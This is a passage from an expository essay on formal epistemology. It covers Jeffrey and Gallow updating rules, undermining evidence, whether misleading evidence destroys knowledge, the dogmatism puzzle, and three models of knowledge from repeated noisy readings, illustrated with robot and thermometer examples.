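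They don't remove the problem, though, because the agent still needs the four probabilities in the table, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't provide them. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, which defends the finer partition, accepts that much of what is interesting about undermining is then settled before the rule applies.

The blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* adds that the partition for human vision would have to cover such things as the lighting, the state of the person's eyes, and whether the person is dreaming. One of the main arguments for Jeffrey's rule was that people can rarely find a proposition detailed enough to capture an experience. A suitable partition may be just as hard to find, which weakens that argument. According to Miller, Weisberg draws a more modest lesson in conversation, that Bayesians should adopt an objective version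 of their theory in which agents can update directly on perceptual states.

### Gallow's rule for theory-dependent evidence

Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument and proposes a different rule. On this approach, an experience may provide different evidence depending on which background theory is true. If the lighting is white, the robot's evidence is that the object is red. If the lighting is red, it has no evidence about the colour. In general, the agent has a set of background theories t₁, …, tₙ, of which exactly one is true, and each theory tᵢ comes with the evidence eᵢ that the agent has if that theory is true. The new probabilities are:

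P⁺(H) = P(H | t₁ & e₁) × P(t₁) + … + P(H | tₙ & eₙ) × P(tₙ)

In Gallow's example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. Beforehand, she thought it equally likely to be red or green, and she was 90% confident that the lighting was normal and 10% confident that a trick light was on, which can make an object appear any colour. The rule raises her confidence that the cube is red to 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 95%. If she then learns that the trick light was on, her confidence falls back to 50%.

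This differs from conditioning on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". Conditioning on that claim would rule out a green cube in normal lighting, and so raise Sabeen's probability for the trick light from 10% to 18% if the cube looked red. It would rise by the same amount if the cube looked green, so she would become more suspicious of the lighting whatever she saw. Gallow describes a bookmaker who exploits this by selling her a bet for $99 before she looks, which pays $110 if the lighting is normal, and buying it back for $90 afterwards, so that she loses $9 for certain.

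Applied to the camera, Gallow's rule gives 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 90%, after the report and 50% after the robot learns L, so it handles the undermining evidence correctly. But it leaves the probability of red lighting at 20%, when the report should have raised it to 33%. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* makes this objection with the example of a hat that looks red, as one would expect it to under a red light.

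Gallow anticipates the problem and multiplies each term by a factor based on how well each theory predicted the evidence common to all of them. That evidence, the camera's report, had a probability of 50% under white lighting, 100% under red lighting and 60% overall, so the factors are 5/6 and 5/3. The probability of red lighting then rises to 33%, and the belief in R is 83%. Ordinary conditioning on the report gives the same answer if the camera makes no mistakes under white light, which this application of Gallow's rule assumes.

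Huber and *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* show that Gallow's two rules are special cases of Jeffrey's rule, applied to combinations of theories and evidence. So Gallow's proposal is best understood as a way to calculate some of the probabilities required by Wagner's finer partition. Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, also finds that Jeffrey's rule conflicts with holism, and defends a different replacement for it on grounds of accuracy.

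Gallow's simpler rule has its own problem with order. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be dim, medium or bright, and an object is equally likely to be red or not. One camera works only in dim or medium light, and another only in medium or bright light. Both report "red". If the robot applies the rule after each report, starting with the first camera, it ends with probabilities of 33% for dim, 44% for medium and 22% for bright. If it starts with the second camera, the figures for dim and bright swap places.

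Gallow proposes that the agent keep its original probabilities and all its evidence. Each time new evidence arrives, the agent combines it with the earlier evidence and applies the rule once to the original probabilities. The robot then ends at 33% for each setting, whichever camera reported first. Unlike with ordinary conditioning, the agent can't discard the evidence after each update and still get the same final answer.

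### Doubting the record itself

Conditioning on the camera's report works because the robot is certain what the report was. Gallow argues that the same problem then arises for the report itself. Suppose Sabeen conditions on the claim that the cube appears red, and then learns that a neuroscientist has given her a drug that makes her a poor judge of how things appear. If the drug and the appearance started out independent, she can't lower her confidence that the cube appeared red, for the same reason that the first robot couldn't lower its confidence in the colour.

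A corrupted log poses the same problem for the robot. Suppose one log entry in ten is corrupted, and a corrupted entry reads "red" 60% of the time whatever the camera reported. The robot should then condition on what the entry reads, which moves its belief in R to 74% instead of 77%. If it later learns that the entry was corrupted, its belief returns to 50%. But conditioning this way makes the robot certain of what the entry reads, and it could be wrong about that too.

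Gallow leaves open whether doubt has to stop at some level. The argument shows only that if every proposition an agent learns from experience can be undermined, then conditioning on any of them as a certainty will eventually cause trouble. For a robot, this is partly an engineering question, because its designers can add a variable for each fault likely enough to matter and accept a small risk from the rest.

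### What the agent has to keep

An agent can discount a source afterwards only if it kept the source's report or enough information to work out how its conclusion depended on that report. If the robot kept the probabilities of all four combinations of colour and lighting, it could delete the report and still respond correctly to news of a red lamp. It could not do so with only the separate figures of 77% for a red object and 33% for red lighting, because they don't show how the object's colour and the lighting depend on each other.

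The four probabilities are enough only for faults that the robot had already considered. Suppose it learns instead that the lamp was white but a wiring fault had reversed the camera's reports. The report "red" should now count as evidence against the object being red, and the robot should put the probability that it is red at 10%. The robot can work this out only if it kept the report, because the four probabilities don't show what the camera reported.

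An agent also needs to keep reports from different sources separate. Suppose the robot reads a label that favours "red" by 2 to 1 and doesn't depend on the lighting. With the camera's report and the label, its belief in R is 87%. When it learns that the lamp was red, its belief should fall to 67%, the level the label alone supports. If it had merged the two reports into a single figure, it could not tell how far to lower its belief. Returning to 50% would discard the label's evidence as well as the camera's.

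How a report reached an agent can affect what the agent should conclude from it. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) gives an example in which Al and Betty each toss a coin, and an observer learns that at least one landed heads. If the observer reads this on a sign and sees neither coin land, the probability that both landed heads is 1/3. If the observer instead sees one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, the probability is 1/2, because the unseen coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Yablo uses such cases to argue for a non-rigid updating rule, but allows that an agent could instead include in its evidence how it learned the information. An observer who stored only "at least one coin landed heads" could not use either approach.

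## Why order-independent knowledge can be lost

A robot loses confidence it had gained from its camera when it learns that its lamp was red. In *Knowledge from multiple experiences*, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an agent can also lose knowledge, even through misleading evidence. If knowledge could only grow and the order of the evidence made no difference, an agent could gain knowledge by trusting one accurate reading over any number of misleading ones.

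### Three conditions on knowledge

As before, an agent takes a series of readings of water at a fixed temperature. A possible world consists of a real value r and a sequence of apparent values A = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. In the world (20, ⟨20, 80⟩), the water is at 20 degrees and the readings are 20 and then 80.

Eₜ(r, A) is the set of worlds that the agent's knowledge does not rule out after t readings. Realₜ(r, A) is the set of temperatures that the water has in those worlds. The smaller the set, the more the agent knows. The argument uses three conditions:

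- No Defeat: if t ≤ t′, then Eₜ(r, A) ⊇ Eₜ′(r, A). Later readings can rule out more worlds, but they never bring one back.
- Commutativity: if A and A′ contain exactly the same appearances up to time t, in any order, then Eₜ(r, A) = Eₜ(r, A′).
- No Future Dependence: if A and A′ are identical up to time t, then Realₜ(r, A) = Realₜ(r, A′). What the agent knows now about the temperature does not depend on readings still to come.

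No Future Dependence covers only the temperature, because some knowledge does depend on the future. As Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, whether people know that they aren't about to see a polka-dotted elephant dancing depends on whether they are about to see one. Commutativity also has to be restricted to the temperature, because an agent that remembers its readings knows which came first and so can't know exactly the same things in both orders. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the possible temperatures are the same in both orders, Realₜ(r, A) = Realₜ(r, A′).

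### The leap of faith

Suppose the water is at 20 degrees and the agent's only reading is 20. If agents can learn anything from readings, this one should know roughly how warm the water is. Say it knows the temperature is between 15 and 25 degrees.

Now suppose that three more readings follow, all of 80. No Future Dependence implies that these later readings don't affect how much the agent knew after the first. No Defeat implies that the agent knows at least that much after the fourth. Commutativity implies that an agent that gets the readings in the order 80, 80, 80, 20 also knows at least that much.

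| Readings (real value 20) | Time | Temperatures still possible | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | After reading 1 | 15 to 25 | One good reading gives knowledge |
| 20, 80, 80, 80 | After reading 1 | 15 to 25 | No Future Dependence |
| 20, 80, 80, 80 | After reading 4 | 15 to 25 at most | No Defeat |
| 80, 80, 80, 20 | After reading 4 | 15 to 25 at most | Commutativity |

The agent in the last row has three readings of 80 and one of 20, yet it knows the water is near 20. Goldstein and Hawthorne call this an epistemic leap of faith. They describe theories on which such a leap can yield knowledge as Kierkegaardian, after the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, and credit the line of thought to Jeremy Goodman and Yoaav Isaacs.

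A simple model shows how large the leap is. Suppose the water is equally likely to be at 20 or at 80, and each reading is right nine times in ten, independently of the others. A single reading of 20 makes it 90% likely that the water is at 20. After readings of 80, 80, 80 and 20, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of 80, so the probability of 20 is about 1.2%. The agent would know something that its readings make very improbable. The argument would work equally well with 300 readings of 80.

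The conditions also imply that two agents with the same readings in the same order could know opposite things, one that the water is cold and the other that it is hot. Suppose the readings are 80, 80, 80 and 20, but the water really is at 80. By the same reasoning, the agent's first reading gives it lasting knowledge that the water is near 80. If knowing something requires believing it, and the agents' beliefs depend only on their readings, each agent would have to believe both that the water is cold and that it is hot. Goldstein and Hawthorne allow readers to treat their models as describing what an agent is in a position to know, whether or not it believes it. The agents then need not hold contradictory beliefs, but neither could tell from its readings which of the two things it was in a position to know.

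### Scepticism about the first reading

A sceptic could deny that the first reading gives knowledge. But the same argument works with a hundred readings of 20, followed by enough readings of 80 to outweigh them. To block every version, the sceptic has to deny that evidence ever gives knowledge if later evidence could outweigh it. That would rule out most of what people ordinarily take themselves to know.

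In *Defeatism Defeated*, Baker-Hytch and Benton raise a related problem for philosophers who think that agents lose knowledge of a claim when it becomes less probable. These philosophers have to limit the agent's evidence to appearances, such as "the thermometer reads 20", because if the evidence included the temperature itself, no later reading could make that temperature less probable. But the appearance doesn't favour "the water is at 20" over "the water is not at 20, but the thermometer reads 20", because the second hypothesis guarantees the reading. So Baker-Hytch and Benton doubt that appearances alone could have given the agent knowledge.

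In the simple model, a reading of 20 raises the probability that the water is at 20 from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. It raises the probability of a misleading reading of 20 from 5% to 10%, a factor of 2. This sceptical hypothesis gains more in proportion, but is still only one ninth as probable as the first. The objection therefore works only if knowing a claim requires evidence that favours it over every rival, rather than evidence that leaves it probable enough.

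### Making knowledge depend on the future

Someone who denies No Future Dependence can say that the first reading gave the agent knowledge only if no run of misleading readings was going to follow. Goldstein and Hawthorne admit that this condition is open to doubt. In a well-known example, a traveller looks at the one real barn in an area full of fakes, and many philosophers think the traveller doesn't know it is a barn. Goldstein and Hawthorne are not convinced that the traveller would also lack this knowledge when they looked if the fakes were built soon afterwards and then produced misleading experiences. If a person looks at a working watch and says they know it is seven o'clock, it is hard to believe that someone could make this statement false two minutes later by showing them a stopped clock that reads 7:10.

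Some theories of knowledge give a reason to deny the condition. Baker-Hytch and Benton describe a view on which a truth can prevent an agent from knowing something, even if the agent is unaware of it, if learning it would make the agent's belief unjustified. "The next three readings will be 80" seems to be such a truth. But Baker-Hytch and Benton object to a similar proposal because there may always be some truth, such as the fact that somebody disagrees, that would lead a person to drop a belief. A theory of this kind needs to explain which truths matter, or it will imply that people know very little.

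Denying No Future Dependence would also make No Defeat much less interesting. The agent would never lose knowledge to misleading readings, but only because it would never have had the knowledge if such readings were coming. And nobody could tell whether a robot now knows that a valve is closed without knowing what its sensors will report tomorrow.

### Counting earlier knowledge as evidence

When the readings of 80 arrive, an agent that already knows the water is near 20 may have different evidence from one that doesn't. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that an agent's evidence consists of everything it knows. On this view, the first reading adds to the agent's evidence the fact that the water is between 15 and 25 degrees, which then has a probability of 1. Baker-Hytch and Benton point out that further evidence can't lower the probability of something already in the evidence.

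They don't discuss order, but their point suggests a way to deny Commutativity. An agent that starts with three readings of 80 never had the fact about the water as part of its evidence, and can reasonably dismiss the reading of 20 that follows. The two agents have the same readings but different total evidence, so they can know different things. This is a version of the objection that rearranging evidence can change the total evidence.

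But the reply assumes the agent still knows the water is near 20 after three readings of 80. If those readings destroy that knowledge, the fact is no longer part of the agent's evidence, and its probability can fall. So the view that evidence is knowledge doesn't settle whether Commutativity or No Defeat is false.

An agent also can't use the reply to decide what to believe, because it can't tell whether its first reading was accurate. If the water is at 80 and the first reading is 20, the agent will think it knows the water is near 20, and will keep thinking so through three accurate readings. In the simple model, an agent that always sticks with the first of four readings is right 90% of the time, while one that follows the majority and breaks ties at random is right about 97% of the time.

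### Giving up No Defeat

Goldstein and Hawthorne give up No Defeat. The agent that starts with a reading of 20 knows at first that the water is near 20, but loses this knowledge when the readings of 80 outweigh that first reading. The agent that starts with the readings of 80 never gains this knowledge.

Moeller (2014), in *Defeasible Knowledge*, describes a similar verdict as standard among philosophers. Jack reads a true report in *The Guardian* that Manchester United won a match, and then a false report in *The Times*, which he trusts equally, that they lost. The standard verdict is that he no longer knows that they won, even if he still believes it. If he had read *The Times* first, the verdict would be that the false report prevented him from gaining the knowledge. He ends up without the knowledge in either order, as Commutativity requires.

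The leap-of-faith argument shows only that some misleading evidence destroys knowledge, not how much it takes. A single contrary report may not be enough. In an example from Baker-Hytch and Benton, a person warmed by a heater can still know that they are hot when someone tells them they are cold.

Ye (2015), in *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle*, gives another argument against No Defeat that doesn't rely on order. It adapts a proof by the philosopher Ram Neta that an agent can lose any knowledge whose probability on its evidence is below 1. Suppose an agent knows that the water is near 20, with a probability of 99%. Someone tosses a coin 20 times out of sight. Any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a million. Let Z be the true claim that the sequence that came up did so, and suppose the agent learns for certain that either Z is true or the water is not near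 20. What it learns is true, because Z is true. But Z was much less probable than the 1% chance that the water is not near 20, so the probability that the water is near 20 falls from 99% to about 0.01%.

Few agents will ever receive evidence like that. But the proof shows that if knowledge requires a high probability on the agent's evidence, No Defeat holds only if everything the agent knows has a probability of 1, because anything less probable could be lost when the agent learns something true.

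### Philosophers who doubt that knowledge is lost

Misleading evidence often destroys knowledge because people stop believing what the evidence seems to refute. Philosophers disagree about whether agents that keep believing still have knowledge. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that they can, and calls this unreasonable knowledge. Nagel explains the view with the example of a person who sees something in good conditions and ignores a false report that conditions are bad. On this view, the person is still using a method that runs no risk of error in those conditions. The person is unreasonable because a disposition to ignore such reports would lead to false beliefs in many other cases. On Lasonen-Aarnio's account, people deny that this is knowledge because unreasonable beliefs usually aren't knowledge.

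This account gives no obvious reason to treat the two orders differently. If trusting the reading of 20 is safe when it comes first, it should be equally safe when it comes last. Someone who accepts the account could therefore also accept the leap of faith, and say that the agent gains knowledge but is unreasonable to believe what it knows. That is less absurd than calling the leap reasonable. But the account fits the thermometer case poorly, because a thermometer that gives three wrong readings out of four could easily have given a fourth wrong one. The account is more plausible when the misleading evidence comes from a different source, such as a false report about the lighting.

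Baker-Hytch and Benton use the norm that people should believe only what they know to explain the intuition that knowledge is lost. Anyone trying to follow this norm should give up a belief once they think it isn't knowledge. Similarly, drivers must stop at red lights, so a driver who believes a light is red should stop. A driver who mistakes a green light for red and drives on obeys the traffic rule but still deserves criticism. In the same way, a person who wrongly thinks they have lost their knowledge, and goes on believing, may still know but deserve criticism.

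One weakness of this explanation is that a stubborn enough agent can avoid criticism. Baker-Hytch and Benton accept that someone who dismisses the counter-evidence as irrelevant never comes to think that their belief isn't knowledge, and so doesn't break the second norm. They suggest that whether dismissing evidence this way is a bad habit depends on how often it leads the person to believe things they don't know.

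They point out that looking at an object in good light while ignoring evidence of bad light is about as reliable as simply looking at it in good light. This is equally true if the evidence of bad light came first. Anyone who relies on this point must therefore either accept that an agent can gain knowledge by ignoring earlier evidence, as in the leap of faith, or explain why knowledge is easier to keep than to gain. One explanation could be that earlier knowledge counts as evidence, but this would mean giving up Commutativity.

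Moeller discusses another possibility, based on Williamson's argument that people can know things even when their evidence makes it almost certain that they don't know them. Suppose an agent knows 500 facts, and for each one its evidence leaves an independent 1% chance that it doesn't know it. The chance that it knows all 500 is then less than 1%, yet if it can combine them by deduction, it knows that all of them are true. Perhaps Jack likewise still knows who won, although his evidence makes it very unlikely that he does. But the leap of faith has a further difficulty, because the readings alone make it improbable that the water is near 20, and not just that the agent knows it is.

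Nagel agrees with the standard verdict but explains it differently. Suppose Hank sees his hand, and then hears a convincing but false report that a drug is making him hallucinate. If he insists that the hand is there, he has gone from simply believing what he sees to thinking about whether to trust his eyes. He disregards evidence as he does so, which is not a generally safe way to reach the truth. He has lost the basis of his knowledge, although nothing was wrong with it. If he heard the report first, he would be thinking this way from the start, so he would lack knowledge in either order. If he forgot the report and looked again, he could know again.

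This account is promising for human perception but harder to apply to a robot that calculates a temperature from its readings. The robot was reasoning from evidence all along, so it doesn't switch to another kind of thinking when it gets the readings of 80. The simpler explanation for the robot is that its evidence no longer supports the conclusion well enough.

### The dogmatism puzzle

If people know something, they can infer that any evidence against it is misleading. It seems pointless to consider evidence they know to be misleading, so they seem entitled to ignore all future evidence against what they know. Saul Kripke discovered this puzzle, known as the dogmatism puzzle, and Gilbert Harman introduced it to the philosophical literature in 1973.

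In Harman's example, which Ye discusses, someone knows that Tom stole a book from the library. Tom's mother, whom this person considers very reliable, then says that Tom's twin brother stole it. Knowing that Tom did it seems to justify ignoring her. Harman answers that her testimony destroys this knowledge, so the person no longer knows that the testimony is misleading.

This answer depends on rejecting No Defeat, and Ye argues that any solution must reject it. If counter-evidence can't defeat knowledge, then whatever the agent knows must have a probability of 1, and evidence against it won't lower that probability as long as the agent keeps its earlier evidence. The agent would then have no reason to change its mind, so dogmatism would follow even without the step about ignoring misleading evidence.

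Rejecting No Defeat doesn't solve the whole puzzle. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that some counter-evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. An agent who receives such evidence still knows that it is misleading, and could apparently ignore it without losing any confidence.

Ye replies that knowing evidence is misleading doesn't always entitle people to ignore it. They can use evidence to work out a probability without accepting what it supports. The valve robot knows that exactly one of its two conflicting reports is misleading, but it is still right to use both.

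A rule of ignoring weak counter-evidence would also make an agent's beliefs depend on how the evidence is divided. Suppose that, in the simple model, three readings of 20 have raised the agent's probability to 99.9%, and knowledge requires 95%. One reading of 80 would lower it to 98.8%, which is still enough, so the agent ignores the reading and stays at 99.9%. It ignores each later reading of 80 for the same reason. Two readings of 80 arriving together would have lowered the probability to 90%, and the agent would have lost its knowledge.

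Harman's answer also leaves open whether an agent may, before the evidence arrives and while it still has its knowledge, avoid people who disagree or take a pill that would stop it from changing its mind. One answer is to let probabilities guide the decision, since even a small chance of being wrong can make free evidence worth having. Salow (2024) objects in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that this either gives knowledge no significant role in decisions or makes people lose knowledge whenever they have to decide whether to look further. The first consequence need not be a problem for a robot built to act on probabilities, but Salow looks for a solution that avoids both.

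The solution begins with Preservation, the principle that people may keep all their beliefs when they learn something consistent with everything they are entitled to believe. Suppose someone reads in *The Times* that Arsenal won. They will normally expect *The Guardian* to report a win too. If Preservation is true, they can't believe that Arsenal won while leaving open that they will find strong evidence against it, so they have no reason to avoid *The Guardian*. A surprising report could still destroy their knowledge, so accepting Preservation doesn't mean accepting No Defeat.

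Salow also gives a case where Preservation seems to fail. A person lifts a suitcase, judges that it weighs about 15 kg, and is entitled to believe only that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. They leave open that it weighs more than 17.5 kg, but if they discovered that it did, they should no longer be sure that it weighs less than 18 kg. This raises the question of whether they should avoid finding out, to protect a belief they take to be true.

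The case for avoiding the evidence relies on what Salow calls Weak Dominance, the rule that you should choose an option if you believe it would be at least as good as the alternative and might be better. Not finding out seems to meet this test, because finding out could only make the person lose a true belief. Salow replaces this rule with Conditional Dominance, on which you should choose an option if you believe it would be better than the alternative if the two are not equally good. Finding out makes a difference only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. On that supposition, the person doesn't believe that it weighs less than 18 kg, and so doesn't believe that keeping the belief would be better. The argument for avoiding the evidence therefore fails.

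The same reasoning applies to an agent with a single reading of 20. Even if it is confident that further readings will agree, it has no reason to switch off its thermometer in advance, because if the next three readings were all 80, there would be a good chance that the water was not near 20. But Conditional Dominance doesn't always give the agent a reason to take more readings. If contrary readings would leave it merely unsure of the temperature, the rule doesn't determine whether being unsure would be better than keeping the original belief. Salow suggests that the agent should then treat being unsure as the better option, just as someone may sensibly bet on the horse most likely to win without believing that it will.

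## Three models of knowledge from several noisy readings

Even if misleading readings can destroy knowledge, it isn't obvious how many it takes or how much knowledge survives. In *Knowledge from multiple experiences*, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare three rules for working this out: Intersectivism, Centrism and Probabilism. Each extends Timothy Williamson's model of a single reading. All three can satisfy Commutativity, but they differ on whether knowledge can be lost and what repeated readings add to it.

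### Williamson's model of a single reading

In Williamson's model, from *Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic* (2013), an agent takes one reading, a, of a quantity whose true value is r. The agent's knowledge leaves open every value r′ for which:

|r′ − a| ≤ |r − a| + m

The left side is how wrong the reading would be if the value were r′, and |r − a| is how wrong it actually is. A value stays possible unless it would make the reading's error exceed the actual error by more than the margin m. With m = 5 and a reading of 20:

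| True value | Actual error | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 15 to 25 |
| 24 | 4 | 11 to 29 |
| 80 | 60 | −45 to 85 |

The formula gives the smallest range that meets two requirements. The range must be centred on the reading, because the reading doesn't favour either side, and it must include everything within m of the true value, because the agent's senses or instruments aren't perfectly precise.

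In Williamson's model, the agent knows less when the reading is wrong, even though the agent can't see the error. Nagel (2012), in *Motivating Williamson’s Model Gettier Cases*, explains why. Williamson assumes that a reading can be wrong by any amount, so a reading of 20 could occur at any temperature. Nobody can know something false, so if every agent with that reading knew the same things about the temperature, none of them would know anything about it. To avoid this scepticism, Williamson lets agents with accurate readings know more. Nagel questions the assumption about error. If a thermometer could never be wrong by more than 5 degrees, and the agent knew this, a reading of 10 would show that the temperature was not 20, whatever the actual temperature was.

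*Epistemology Normalized* (Goodman and Salow, 2022) explains cases like this by how normal each situation is. When a bathroom scale reads 175.4 pounds, it is less normal for the person to weigh 190 pounds than 176. People know they are not in any situation sufficiently less normal than their actual one. This makes knowledge asymmetric. In the table, an agent at 20 degrees can rule out 80, but an agent at 80 degrees with the same reading can't rule out 20.

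Williamson used the model to find Gettier cases, which are justified true beliefs that fall short of knowledge. Suppose an agent always believes that the temperature is between 15 and 25 when the reading is 20. If the temperature is really 24, the belief is true and seems justified, but the agent knows only that the temperature is between 11 and 29. *A note on Williamson's Gettier cases in epistemic logic* (2024) argues that someone who equates knowledge with justified true belief can reasonably reject Williamson's rule for which values stay possible.

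The model also allows an agent to know something without knowing that it knows it. When the temperature is 20 degrees, the agent knows that it is between 15 and 25. But for all the agent knows, the temperature is 25, and then it would know only that the temperature was between 10 and 30. *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm* (Cohen and Comesaña 2013) defends rival models in which agents who know something always know that they know it.

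### Intersectivism

The simplest way to handle several readings is to work out what each would teach by itself and combine the results. Writing E(r, aᵢ) for the values that Williamson's rule leaves open after reading aᵢ alone, Intersectivism gives:

Realₜ(r, A) = E(r, a₁) ∩ E(r, a₂) ∩ … ∩ E(r, aₜ)

A value stays possible only if it is consistent with every reading. The order of the readings makes no difference, because set intersection is commutative. But each new reading can only shrink the set of possible values or leave it unchanged, so the agent can never lose knowledge.

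Suppose the water is at 20 degrees and the readings are 20, 80, 80 and 80. The reading of 20 leaves open temperatures from 15 to 25 degrees. Each reading of 80 is off by 60 degrees, so it leaves open everything within 65 degrees of 80, or 15 to 145. These ranges overlap from 15 to 25, so the three wrong readings have no effect. The final range is the same with the readings reversed, which is the leap of faith that led Goldstein and Hawthorne to give up No Defeat.

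Under this rule, very inaccurate readings can also give the agent precise knowledge. If a reading is too low by d, its range extends to d + m above the reading, which is m above the true value. The range from a reading that is too high extends down to m below the true value. So once the agent has one reading on each side of the true value, it knows that value to within m, however wrong the readings are. If the water is at 50 degrees and m is 5, readings of 45 and 55 leave a range of 45 to 55, and so do readings of 45 and 75, or of −500 and 900.

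Accurate readings can't improve on this. One reading of 50 leaves 45 to 55, and so do a hundred of them.

Goldstein and Hawthorne add that Intersectivism conflicts with the normality explanation. Suppose the readings are 20 and 80. If the water is at 20, the agent can rule out 80, so water at 80 must be less normal than water at 20. But if the water is at 80, the agent can rule out 20, so water at 20 must be less normal than water at 80.

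### Centrism

Centrism replaces the separate readings with their mean. The error of a value is its distance from the mean, multiplied by the number of readings t. A value stays possible if its error exceeds that of the true value by at most m. Dividing by t gives a simpler condition:

|r′ − mean| ≤ |r − mean| + m/t

The mean doesn't depend on the order of the readings, so the final range doesn't either. After 20, 80, 80 and 80, the mean is 65, which is 45 degrees above the true value of 20. The margin is 5/4, or 1.25, so everything within 46.25 degrees of 65 stays possible.

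| Readings so far (true value 20) | Intersectivism | Centrism |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |
| 20, 80 | 15 to 25 | 17.5 to 82.5 |
| 20, 80, 80 | 15 to 25 | 18.3 to 101.7 |
| 20, 80, 80, 80 | 15 to 25 | 18.75 to 111.25 |
| 80 | 15 to 145 | 15 to 145 |
| 80, 80 | 15 to 145 | 17.5 to 142.5 |
| 80, 80, 80 | 15 to 145 | 18.3 to 141.7 |
| 80, 80, 80, 20 | 15 to 25 | 18.75 to 111.25 |

Under Centrism, the agent learns from an accurate first reading that the water is no warmer than 25 degrees, then loses this knowledge because of the second reading.

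A milder example has a true value of 50 and readings of 50 and then 75. The range goes from 45 to 55 after the first reading to 47.5 to 77.5 after the second, so the agent no longer knows that the water is not at 70. (An archived draft of the paper gives the upper limit as 82.5, but 77.5 is what the formula yields.)

Centrism also lets repeated readings add knowledge. One reading of 50 gives a range of 45 to 55, and a second reading of 50 narrows it to 47.5 to 52.5. But the range narrows too quickly. If readings have independent random errors with the same spread, the typical error of their mean falls with the square root of their number, so four readings halve it, while centrism divides the margin by four.

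Some quantities have no suitable mean. If an agent glances at an unmarked clock four times and the hand seems to point to 12, 3, 6 and 9, no position on the dial is the centre of the four. A more general weakness is that Centrism doesn't account for how likely each value was to produce the readings. Under Centrism, an agent in water at 50 degrees learns as much from readings of 20, 80, 20 and 80 as from four readings of 50, even if the thermometer is hardly ever off by 30 degrees.

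### Probabilism

Probabilism, the rule that Goldstein and Hawthorne prefer, starts from the probability of each value given the readings. Simply ruling out every value less probable than the true one would let an agent know something that is improbable on its evidence. Suppose a reading of 3 gives the value 3 a probability of 40% and each of 1, 2, 4 and 5 a probability of 15%. If the value is 3, the agent would know this, despite a 60% probability on its evidence that the value is something else.

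To avoid such results, Probabilism has two thresholds. Whatever the agent knows must have a probability of at least g, and the agent can't rule out a value whose probability is at least s times that of the true value. The possible values are found in three steps:

1. Rank the values by their probability given the readings.
2. Starting from the most probable, include values in order, taking ties together, until the set contains the true value and has a total probability of at least g.
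3. Add any other value whose probability is at least s times that of the true value.

Suppose a quantity can be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and a reading of 1 gives these values probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Let g = 0.7 and s = 2/3. The values 1, 2 and 3 together have a probability of 75%, which meets the first threshold.

| True value | Set after step 2 | Lowest probability that step 3 includes | Values still possible |
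|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 20% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 16.7% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 13.3% | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6.7% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

As in Williamson's model, the agent knows less the worse its reading fits the facts, and it may know something without knowing that it knows it. If the value is 2, the agent knows that the value is at most 3. But for all it knows, the value is 3, in which case it would not know that the value is at most 3.

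The rule compares values one at a time. If the true value is 1, the agent leaves open 3, which has a probability of 20%, but rules out 4 and 5, which together have a probability of 25%. Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this consequence.

### When disagreeing readings teach more

If knowledge depends on probability, two readings that are both wrong can teach more than two that are both right. In another example from the paper, the five values are equally likely beforehand. The middle columns show how often each value produces readings of 1, 5 and 3:

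| True value | Reads 1 | Reads 5 | Reads 3 | Probability after 1 and 5 | Probability after 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 1% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 2.5% | 25% | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 19% | 19% | 22% | 64.3% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 25% | 25% | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| 5 | 1% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 23.3% |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. A value of 3 produces readings of 1 and 5 fairly often, whereas a value of 1 almost never produces a reading of 5, and a value of 5 almost never produces a reading of 1. So after readings of 1 and 5, the value 3 has a probability of 64.3%. Two readings of 3 are weak evidence because every value often produces that reading, and after them 3 is the least probable value.

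If the value is 3 and the thresholds are as before, an agent with readings of 1 and 5 knows that the value is between 2 and 4, but an agent with two readings of 3 knows nothing about it. Under centrism, the two agents know the same thing, because both sets of readings have a mean of 3.

The numbers in this example are odd, since even a single reading of 3 favours 1 and 5 over 3. A variant in the paper avoids this. Suppose water is equally likely to be cold, warm or hot. If it feels hot, it is 80% likely to be hot and 20% likely to be warm, with almost no chance of being cold, and the reverse holds if it feels cold. If it feels warm, it is 60% likely to be warm and 20% likely to be each of the others. Water that feels warm twice is then about 82% likely to be warm, while water that feels cold once and hot once is almost certain to be warm.

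These cases are compatible with the principle that the more accurate an agent's evidence, the more it can know, though they may seem to refute it. Carter and Goldstein, in *Getting Accurate about Knowledge*, apply the principle only to situations with the same evidence, and readings of 1 and 5 are different evidence from two readings of 3.

The table conflicts with the principle if accuracy means closeness to the true value. Suppose both readings are 3. If the true value is 1, the agent can rule out 3, because 14.9% is less than two thirds of 23.3%. If the true value is 3, the agent can't rule out anything, although its readings are perfect. Carter and Goldstein also consider measuring accuracy by how well the probabilities supported by an agent's evidence predict the facts. The conflict may disappear by that standard, because two readings of 3 are then more accurate when the true value is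 1 than when it is 3.

### Knowledge that skips a middle value

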